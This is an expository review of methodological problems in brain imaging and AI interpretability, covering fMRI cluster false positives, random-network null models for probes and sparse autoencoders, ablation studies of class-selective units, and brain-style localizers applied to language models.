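Corrections can rest on false assumptions. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson analysed scans of resting people as if those people had been performing tasks. Any task activity they detected was therefore false, and a method with a nominal 5% error rate should have detected some in 5% of analyses. Across three million analyses, the standard software stayed within this rate for single voxels but exceeded it for clusters, which are groups of adjacent active voxels judged by their size. Certain common settings produced false positives up to 70% of the time, as Miller (2016) reported in *Brain scans are prone to false positives, study says*. The software assumed that the similarity between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so chance produces large clusters more often than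 the software predicts.

A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argues that cluster tests fail only when researchers use a low threshold for including a voxel in a cluster, as the theory behind the tests predicts. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, accept that their first article implied too much damage, and estimate that at least 10% of 23,000 published fMRI studies used the most problematic setting. But they also found inflated error rates with a stricter threshold in some datasets. In one of these, even the permutation test produced too many false positives until they removed artefacts probably caused by breathing and heartbeat.

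Competent analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people and the same nine hypotheses about which regions would be active. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting a significant result was 84% for one hypothesis, between 21% and 37% for five, and 6% for the other three. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. The teams' maps were more alike before thresholds were applied, and pooling those earlier maps produced substantial agreement about the active regions. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams converted graded maps into yes-or-no answers.

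These episodes changed how the field works. The three main software packages now support permutation tests, and researchers increasingly share their data and maps in public archives such as OpenNeuro and NeuroVault. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also recommend registering an analysis in advance and running a "multiverse" of reasonable analyses instead of one. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published the results of 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people to support such comparisons. They still consider the root causes of the variation in results an open question.

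### Testing a finding against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) opens with a demonstration in which a copy of BERT with random weights takes the place of the dead salmon. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Many of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

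Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, so the paper calls this the easy case. The correction would not remove the probe's success, because a random network still carries information about its input. Each word enters the network as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and even when the numbers are random, each word has its own fixed list. The average over a sentence is therefore a scrambled record of its words, and a probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and which with "superb". The random layers scramble this record further but don't erase it.

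The salmon's activity was noise, but the probe correctly shows that sentiment can be decoded from the random network. The mistake would be to attribute this to the network's training.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many random copies of the network and compare. If T measures success, such as the probe's accuracy, and B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high as in the real network) / (B + 1)

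With 100 copies, of which 3 do at least as well as the real network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p = 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 copies. Correcting for multiple comparisons can require more copies. For example, testing all 12 layers of BERT with the Bonferroni correction requires a p of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 copies.

The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each time.

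- **Sentiment.** Using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the real BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random copies. The gap did widen in the later layers, so a larger sample might have revealed a difference.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label.
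- **Coordinates of places.** The researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here they randomized the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38%, while the real layers slightly improved on the random ones. By the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That sounds enormous, but it mostly reflects how little the random copies differ from one another.

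*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the layers that failed the test lack information about parts of speech. "The" is almost always an article, so knowing the word is often enough to identify its part of speech. Accuracy above chance shows that the information is present at a layer. If accuracy exceeds that of a random network, training has made more of the information available there than the words and the architecture would provide anyway, and that increase is the quantity of interest.

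### Choosing a null model

A random network is one kind of null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism being studied. Other null models keep more of the original network, and each rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The whole network | The probe has fitted noise |
| All weights random | Architecture and input | Any network of this shape would retain the information |
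| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned word embeddings | The information was already in the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the network | The result does not depend on that block |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Any set of axes would do as well as the actual units |
| Partly trained network | The effects of early training | The result was there before training finished |

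The right control depends on the claim. Rotating the activations is useless for testing a linear probe, because the probe can learn rotated weights, but it can test whether individual units have a special role. A control that keeps the trained embeddings, as in the experiment on places, tests what the later layers add. It cannot show that the model learned no geography, because the model also learned the embeddings.

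Brain research has a similar problem. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that circular reasoning has affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks. Such reasoning can present existing knowledge as new discovery. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing whether the new finding goes beyond it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

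A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting a network's activations into simpler parts. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a list of activations x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

There are many more directions than units, but only a few of the weights z, called latents, can be nonzero at once. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable concept, such as legal language, even where single units respond to many unrelated things. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model generate an explanation of each one from passages that activate it. The explanation scores highly if a model can use it to predict where the latent will be active.

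In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automatically generated explanations of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The scores fell to near chance in a control that fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding.

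The paper's examples show how a random network can score well. In one random copy, a latent in layer 20 responded to the fragment "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the latent as responding to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". This abstract description made the latent look like it represented a concept, although it only detected one fragment of text.

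To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words and word fragments. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on fragment t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that responds to only one fragment has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random copies. Latents from the noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone proves little. Only the trained models had latents that combined high entropy with good explanations.

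Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In work by Bricken and colleagues, explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, and in a study of chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, the gap was also wider for small models. They suggest that chess differs from language because a particular concept appears only rarely in language, and this sparse pattern lines up with meaning, whereas a useful concept in a board game need not be rare. They conclude that a high average score is poor evidence that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

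Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by leaving the language models intact and holding part of the autoencoder at or near random values, for example by fixing all its directions in advance. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better for making targeted changes to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72), which is a test by intervention. However, the mildest restriction still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves considerable room for learning.

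To test whether autoencoders recover the right features, Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. The best design recovered 43%. That same design recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the problem lies in particular combinations of design and data rather than in autoencoders generally.

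### What a null model cannot settle

A finding can beat every null model in the table and still be only an association. The unit in the earlier example tracks plural subjects but has no outgoing connections, so it has no effect on the verb. It would still beat shuffled labels and, very likely, most random copies of the network. Null models also cannot distinguish between several explanations that fit the same network equally well. Some causal methods need to be checked against null models too, because they can also succeed on random networks.

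A component that fails the test may still be relevant. If a trained model judges reviews mostly by words such as "awful", the information its later layers use may be no easier to read from them than from the layers of a random network. Researchers who compare the model with random copies could then dismiss that information, although every answer the model gives depends on it.

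## Whether units selective for a class matter to the output

Some units in an image-recognition network respond strongly to one kind of picture and hardly at all to others. A unit that responds to dogs might be called a "dog detector", on the assumption that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Researchers have tested this assumption by removing selective units, training networks with few of them, and more recently running similar tests on language models.

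### The class selectivity index

The usual measure of selectivity is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2) = 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class only scores 1.

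Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience. They note that it does not capture all the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class scores low. The index is also a ratio, so it does not depend on how strong the responses are. For example, averages of 0.08 and 0.02 also give 0.6.

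### Why selectivity became evidence of function

For about a century, neuroscientists have studied the brain by measuring how single neurons respond. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel described neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) attribute the focus on clearly tuned neurons partly to technical limits on recording neural activity. Recent studies have found that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon, and that neurons with ambiguous responses often carry a lot of information about the task, especially as a group.

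Researchers brought the same approach to artificial networks. The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that such findings lead people to assume that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the sentiment neuron, the network still detected sentiment about as well as before.

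### The dispute over ablating selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption on three networks: a small one that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), one that sorts small pictures into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one that recognises 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet). They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. They compared this increase with the unit's selectivity using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

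The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095 for the digit network. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Depth may explain part of this, because later layers were more selective and removing their units also did less damage. But when the researchers analysed each layer separately, the relationship was still negative in the early layers, though absent in the later ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) later reported that removing such units can improve classification.

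Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong outcome to measure. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all 365 classes, so losing 23 points on one class lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

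The largest of 365 losses will tend to be large even if much of it is noise, for the same reason that hand-picked voxels show inflated correlations. Noise is an unlikely explanation here, however, because Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of units, and these caused smaller maximum losses than single units did. They also trained a classifier to predict which class would have the largest loss, using only the unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on, while a random guess would be right for fewer than 0.3%.

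Barrett and colleagues accepted that some selective units are critical for individual classes, but pointed out that many are not. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest loss it causes was only about 0.22 in absolute value, so one ranking explains roughly 5% of the variation in the other. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. A single selective unit can matter a great deal for a few classes, but a high selectivity index does not reliably identify such units.

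### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other units learned to work alongside it. Pulling a wall out of a finished house shows whether that house rests on it, but not whether an architect could have designed the house without it. Ablation can also mislead when several units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore intervened on training instead, by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

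loss = classification error − α × μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity. With α = −1, for example, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
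|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | About 1% lower |

Pushing selectivity up instead of down reduced accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, eventually to about 25%.

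A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units into mixtures of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not moved all their selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it hardly changed, so the networks still formed selective mixtures close to the output even though they did not need selective units.

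The gain in accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret than the absence of a loss in accuracy. The penalty affects every parameter, so it is not a clean intervention on selectivity in Woodward's terms, and it may have improved accuracy in some other way. This objection does not affect the main finding, because a network that performs well with very little selectivity is evidence that high performance does not depend on it, regardless of how the network was trained.

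In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied why training produces so many selective units if networks do not need them. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell over the next few passes in all but the last group of layers. A strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training lowered accuracy for as long as it stayed on, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it began after the first pass. Selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage when they were useful. They were not indispensable even at that stage, because networks slowly recovered when the researchers lifted the penalty after a few passes.

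Ranadive and colleagues also found that in the early and middle layers of the finished network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it did more damage.

### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they did not account for how active a unit is. They took four image-recognition networks and sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a given class and how strongly they responded to images in general. For each group, they trained a linear probe to recognise the class. They then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

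The probes did best on groups that were highly selective in either direction, including units that responded more to every other class than to the one in question. Removing those units did not impair recognition of the class. The most damage came from ablating the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active. In one layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while ablating neighbouring groups had far less effect. The pattern was weaker in two of the other networks, where more groups contributed.

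The result helps explain the earlier dispute, because ranking units by selectivity alone mixes a few influential units with many that hardly matter. But the test itself favors strongly active units, because setting a unit to zero changes the network more if the unit was at 8 than if it was at 0.08. A weakly responding unit can also make a large contribution, as Fakhar and colleagues' nearly silent unit shows.

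### Selective features in language models

In language models, recent tests have concentrated on the latents of sparse autoencoders, also called features, rather than on single units. Researchers usually find a feature through the text that activates it, and then use it to change the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether the first step is a good guide to the second. They used four models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each intervention, they estimated the average effect on the output as

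effect ≈ average of (Δ · ∇F)

where Δ is the change made to the activations and ∇F, the gradient, lists how fast the output changes with each activation. They compared this estimate with the effect implied by a linear probe, which predicts the output from a feature's activity.

When the researchers ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe's figures are below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe read only the last word position, so it predicted no change for any feature active only at earlier positions. The probe also predicted the size of effects poorly. For features chosen by a statistical test of importance, the estimated effect was typically 3 to 5% of what the probe implied.

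Guo and colleagues prove that this gap has exactly three sources. The output may respond nonlinearly to a feature's activity, so the trend across many prompts differs from the effect of a small change on any one of them. The feature may rise and fall with others, while the intervention changes that feature alone. Finally, an ablation changes activations most on the prompts where the feature is most active, and the output may be unusually sensitive or insensitive to the feature on those prompts. The gradient also failed for most features when the push was five times the feature's highest normal activation.

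The selection method also affected which features looked important. In every model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by estimated effect had a larger effect on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. In most cases, they also had a larger effect than sets chosen by the difference in average activity between classes, the measure closest to the selectivity index. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied shows a similar mismatch. Of the 100 features closest to the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the two rankings are related, but only loosely.

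*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a small test on GPT-2 in which features selective for a name had specific effects on the output. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Its preference for the right name was measured as the difference between its scores for the right and the wrong name. Some features were active mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67, from a baseline of 3.77, and hardly affected other names.

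However, the most selective features were not the most influential. Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, but removing it lowered the preference by only 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but removing it lowered the preference by 1.16. With ten features, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in eleven, so the result suggests a negative relationship but doesn't establish one.

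Munigety also removed fifteen of the features at once, and the model still got 98% of sentences right. He took this as evidence that the model has other ways to find the answer, but it is weaker support than it seems, because each feature serves mainly one name and most of the fifteen were irrelevant to any given sentence. The results on reworded sentences are a clearer reason not to infer a feature's effect from what activates it. The features remained active for the right names, but the average effect of removing one fell by more than half.

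Some features chosen by their activity do have the expected effects. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), researchers studied a network trained on recordings of neurons and removed the features that responded to stripes at one angle. A decoder then had trouble identifying that angle but not others. Because this test measured what a decoder could read, it does not show that the network itself relied on those features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) offers stronger evidence. It identifies 2,672 neurons in the small language model Pythia-160M that have counterparts in GPT-2. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. However, the researchers selected these neurons because they had counterparts in another model, not because they responded to one class.

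The older conclusion therefore holds in these language models, with a qualification. Selective features can have specific effects on the output, but a feature's selectivity is a poor guide to the size of its effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), citing work by Arad and colleagues, adds that searching for features by their activity can miss useful ones.

### Use, need and the right unit of measurement

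The dispute combined two questions that need different experiments. Ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, and it often does for particular classes. Changing the training can show whether a network needs selective units to perform well, and image classifiers largely do not, at least after the first stage of training. Both findings can hold because a trained network may rely on selective units even if it could have learned to perform well without them. The penalty experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show whether language models need selective units.

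Neither kind of experiment shows that the single unit is the right thing to measure. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn this into a testable question by improving one hypothesis in four steps:

1. Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
2. If selectivity is important, networks will contain selective neurons. This is testable, but such neurons could exist without doing anything.
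3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons will reduce accuracy. This predicts the result of an intervention.
4. Removing neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, will reduce accuracy on pictures containing curves, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on mixtures of neurons, removing a curve-selective mixture will do more damage than removing single neurons.

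The last version compares two explanations and specifies a result that would favour each. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions does not show which is right, because a random mixture of units is not selective for anything in particular. A fair test would compare a bed unit with the mixture of units that responds best to beds.

In large language models, the effect of removing a single neuron may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports how ablating neurons changed a model's ability to predict the text of worked-out reasoning. The model had 250,880 neurons of the kind tested. The median effect of removing one neuron was about a quarter of what rounding errors alone could produce. When the researchers ranked single neurons by their effects on two separate halves of the data, the two rankings had a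 correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons.

However, that outcome is an average over many kinds of text, and Zhou and colleagues' bed unit also looked unimportant on average. A single neuron might have a measurable effect on the few passages that strongly activate it. Groups of neurons chosen by their estimated effects can be highly specific. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the neurons that mattered most for some language tasks disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

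## Locating task-specific units with methods from brain imaging

The class selectivity index compares a unit's response to one class of images with its response to others, but broad abilities like language or arithmetic have no such classes to compare. To find the units responsible for these abilities, researchers have borrowed the functional localizer from brain imaging. This method compares activity during a task with activity during a matched control condition.

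### Finding the language areas in one person's brain

Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, scanned 25 people while they read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords. No voxel responded more to sentences than to nonwords in more than 18 of the 25 people. Averaging such scans voxel by voxel mixes one person's language areas with another person's neighbouring tissue, which can make the areas look less specialized than they are.

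A localizer avoids this by finding the areas separately in each person. Fedorenko and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They mapped where each person's brain responded more to sentences than to nonwords, and laid the 25 maps on top of one another.
2. They divided the combined map into 180 zones around its peaks, and kept the 16 zones in which at least 20 people had some activity.
3. Within each zone, they selected each person's own active voxels.
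4. They measured how those voxels responded in a scanning run that they had left out of the first three steps.

The fourth step prevents the circularity that Vul and colleagues criticized in studies of personality. The researchers also tested a new group of people, using both spoken and written sentences. Ten of the 16 zones passed every test, and three more narrowly failed one. Sentences might hold people's attention better than nonwords, so one experiment added a memory task that was harder for nonwords, and the zones still responded more strongly to sentences.

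Later studies, such as *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, use a simpler rule for the third step. They select the 10% of voxels in each zone with the highest t-values, where t is the difference between the two conditions divided by its uncertainty. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* uses the same rule. Its title states the method's main limit, which is that a localizer finds areas that a task recruits, but people may be able to do the task without them.

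### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, carried the procedure over to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, taken from the human localizer, and recorded the output of every layer. For each unit they then calculated

t = (mean for sentences − mean for nonwords) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

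where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the unit's activation in the two conditions. They ranked all the units by t, set the top ones to zero and compared the damage with that from equally many random units. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310. The ranking returns 1,310 units whether or not any of them has to do with language, which is why the ablation matters.

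The researchers tested ten models on two sets of grammar questions (SyntaxGym and BLiMP) and one broader set (GLUE). These are the average scores:

| Test | Intact model | 1% language units ablated | 1% random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

BLiMP requires choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. Ablation hurt some models' performance far more than others'. In Gemma-2B, ablating 46 units (0.125%) cut the SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%, while ablating the same share made no difference in Llama-3.1-8B.

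The chosen units clearly matter more than random ones. Part of the difference could come from how active they are, because the random sets matched them in number but not in normal activity. Calling them language units is also a problem because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without them cannot understand its input, so it fails every task given in words. In humans, though, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

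### Single and double dissociations

Suppose that ablating one set of units, A, lowers a model's score by 40 points on grammar but only 5 on arithmetic. This single dissociation suggests that A is specific to grammar, but it could also mean that grammar is the more fragile task and any damage would hurt it more. Now suppose that ablating another set, B, lowers the score by 40 points on arithmetic and 5 on grammar. Together these results form a double dissociation, and a difference in fragility can't explain both of them.

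To see why, suppose both tasks depended on one shared resource, and losing more of it never improved performance on either. The ablation that destroyed more of the resource would then do at least as much harm to both tasks as the other ablation, so it could not harm one task more and the other less.

A double dissociation therefore rules out a single shared resource, but the two tasks may still have many units in common. It also does not show which difference between the tasks produces the dissociation. If the arithmetic problems contain digits and the grammar questions do not, B might handle digits in general rather than arithmetic.

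Showing that units are specific to one task requires testing them on a second task, even if they have already been compared with random units. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating units chosen for a part of speech changed Llama-3's labels for 22% of nouns and 59% of adjectives, while ablating random units changed at most 5%. The chosen units evidently matter, but showing that the adjective units are specific to adjectives would require ablating them and testing nouns. Comparing tasks can also reveal units that several tasks share. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examined 67 features of English syntax in seven models and found that various kinds of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, depend on shared units.

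### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for abilities other than language. The first contrasted hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with easy ones (numbers up to 20). In humans, such contrasts pick out the "multiple demand" network, a set of areas that become more active as problems get harder. The second localizer, for theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or want), contrasted ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date.

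They ablated the top 1% of units in ten models and concluded that three models had specialized units for reasoning and four had them for theory of mind. The figures for individual models are hard to interpret. On MATH, a set of mathematics questions with four options each, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 40% to 32% after its arithmetic units were ablated, but scored 42% after random units were ablated. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 49% to about 40% in both cases. Three of the ten models scored below 30% before any ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores could not fall much further. One of these three was counted as specialized.

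The theory-of-mind results were no clearer. Ablating Qwen2.5-3B's theory-of-mind units lowered its accuracy on false-belief questions from 82% to 77%, while ablating random units lowered it to 47%. In Phi-3.5-mini, either ablation lowered accuracy on these questions from 51% to 18%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and raised accuracy on true-belief questions from 86% to over 96%. The model had apparently shifted towards one kind of answer, so the drop doesn't show that it lost the ability to reason about beliefs.

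Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated both localizers on a larger scale, with 11 language models and five vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1% or a random 1%, then measured performance on three tests of false belief and three of mathematics or visual reasoning. Ablating the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than ablating the bottom or random units. On MATH, ablating the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than ablating either the top or the random ones. On all three false-belief tests, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer reduced performance more than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localizer, the opposite of what a dissociation requires.

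The result for the bottom units is less strange given how the units are ranked. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, but the ranking uses t-values, which are lowest for units that are more active in the control condition. A unit whose activation averages 2 for hard sums and 8 for easy ones ranks at the bottom, although it is very active during arithmetic. Subtracting activation on easy sums from activation on hard ones removes much of what all sums have in common, so it is a doubtful way to find the units for mathematics.

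Ten stories per condition is also very few. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% of units would pass a one-sided test at p < 0.01 by chance, which is the same share that the researchers ablated. The two kinds of story also differ in subject. One false-belief story is about a family who leave a game because of rain, while a story in the other condition is about books that describe a country's past prosperity. A unit that responds to any mention of people would therefore rank highly.

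Better stimuli seem to help. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) created four sets of stimuli, with 100 new items per condition, on false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral intent, and added a stricter selection rule that combines several contrasts. They report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units and suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

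### Attribution patching

A localizer ranks units by their activity, and researchers learn how the units affect the output only afterwards. Attribution patching uses an estimate of this effect to rank units. It requires pairs of inputs that differ in one respect and have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

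Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all units at once:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ,original − zᵢ,alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of unit i on each input, and L measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative one. The last term is the gradient, which the estimate assumes to stay constant between the two activations. Three imaginary units show how it behaves:

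| Unit | Activation for "keys" | Activation for "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

A localizer that contrasted plural with singular subjects would rank A and B equally, but attribution patching rules out B because it does not affect the verb. Unit C strongly affects the verb, and the model might fail without it, but C scores zero in attribution patching because it is equally active for both sentences.

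### Units for 46 tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues applied attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that involve different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks were about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine about physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and nine about social reasoning (such as how somebody feels after losing a competition). For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of units in the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each position in the text separately. This was 1,311 to 2,523 units, depending on the model.

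They measured overlap as the number of units that two tasks share divided by the number that belong to either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 1,311 units per task, those averages correspond to about 300 and 76 shared units. Two random sets of that size would share one or two units, so even tasks from different domains share far more than expected by chance.

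Han and colleagues tested the effects of the top units for one task by ablating them while the model performed another. They replaced each unit's activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
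|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

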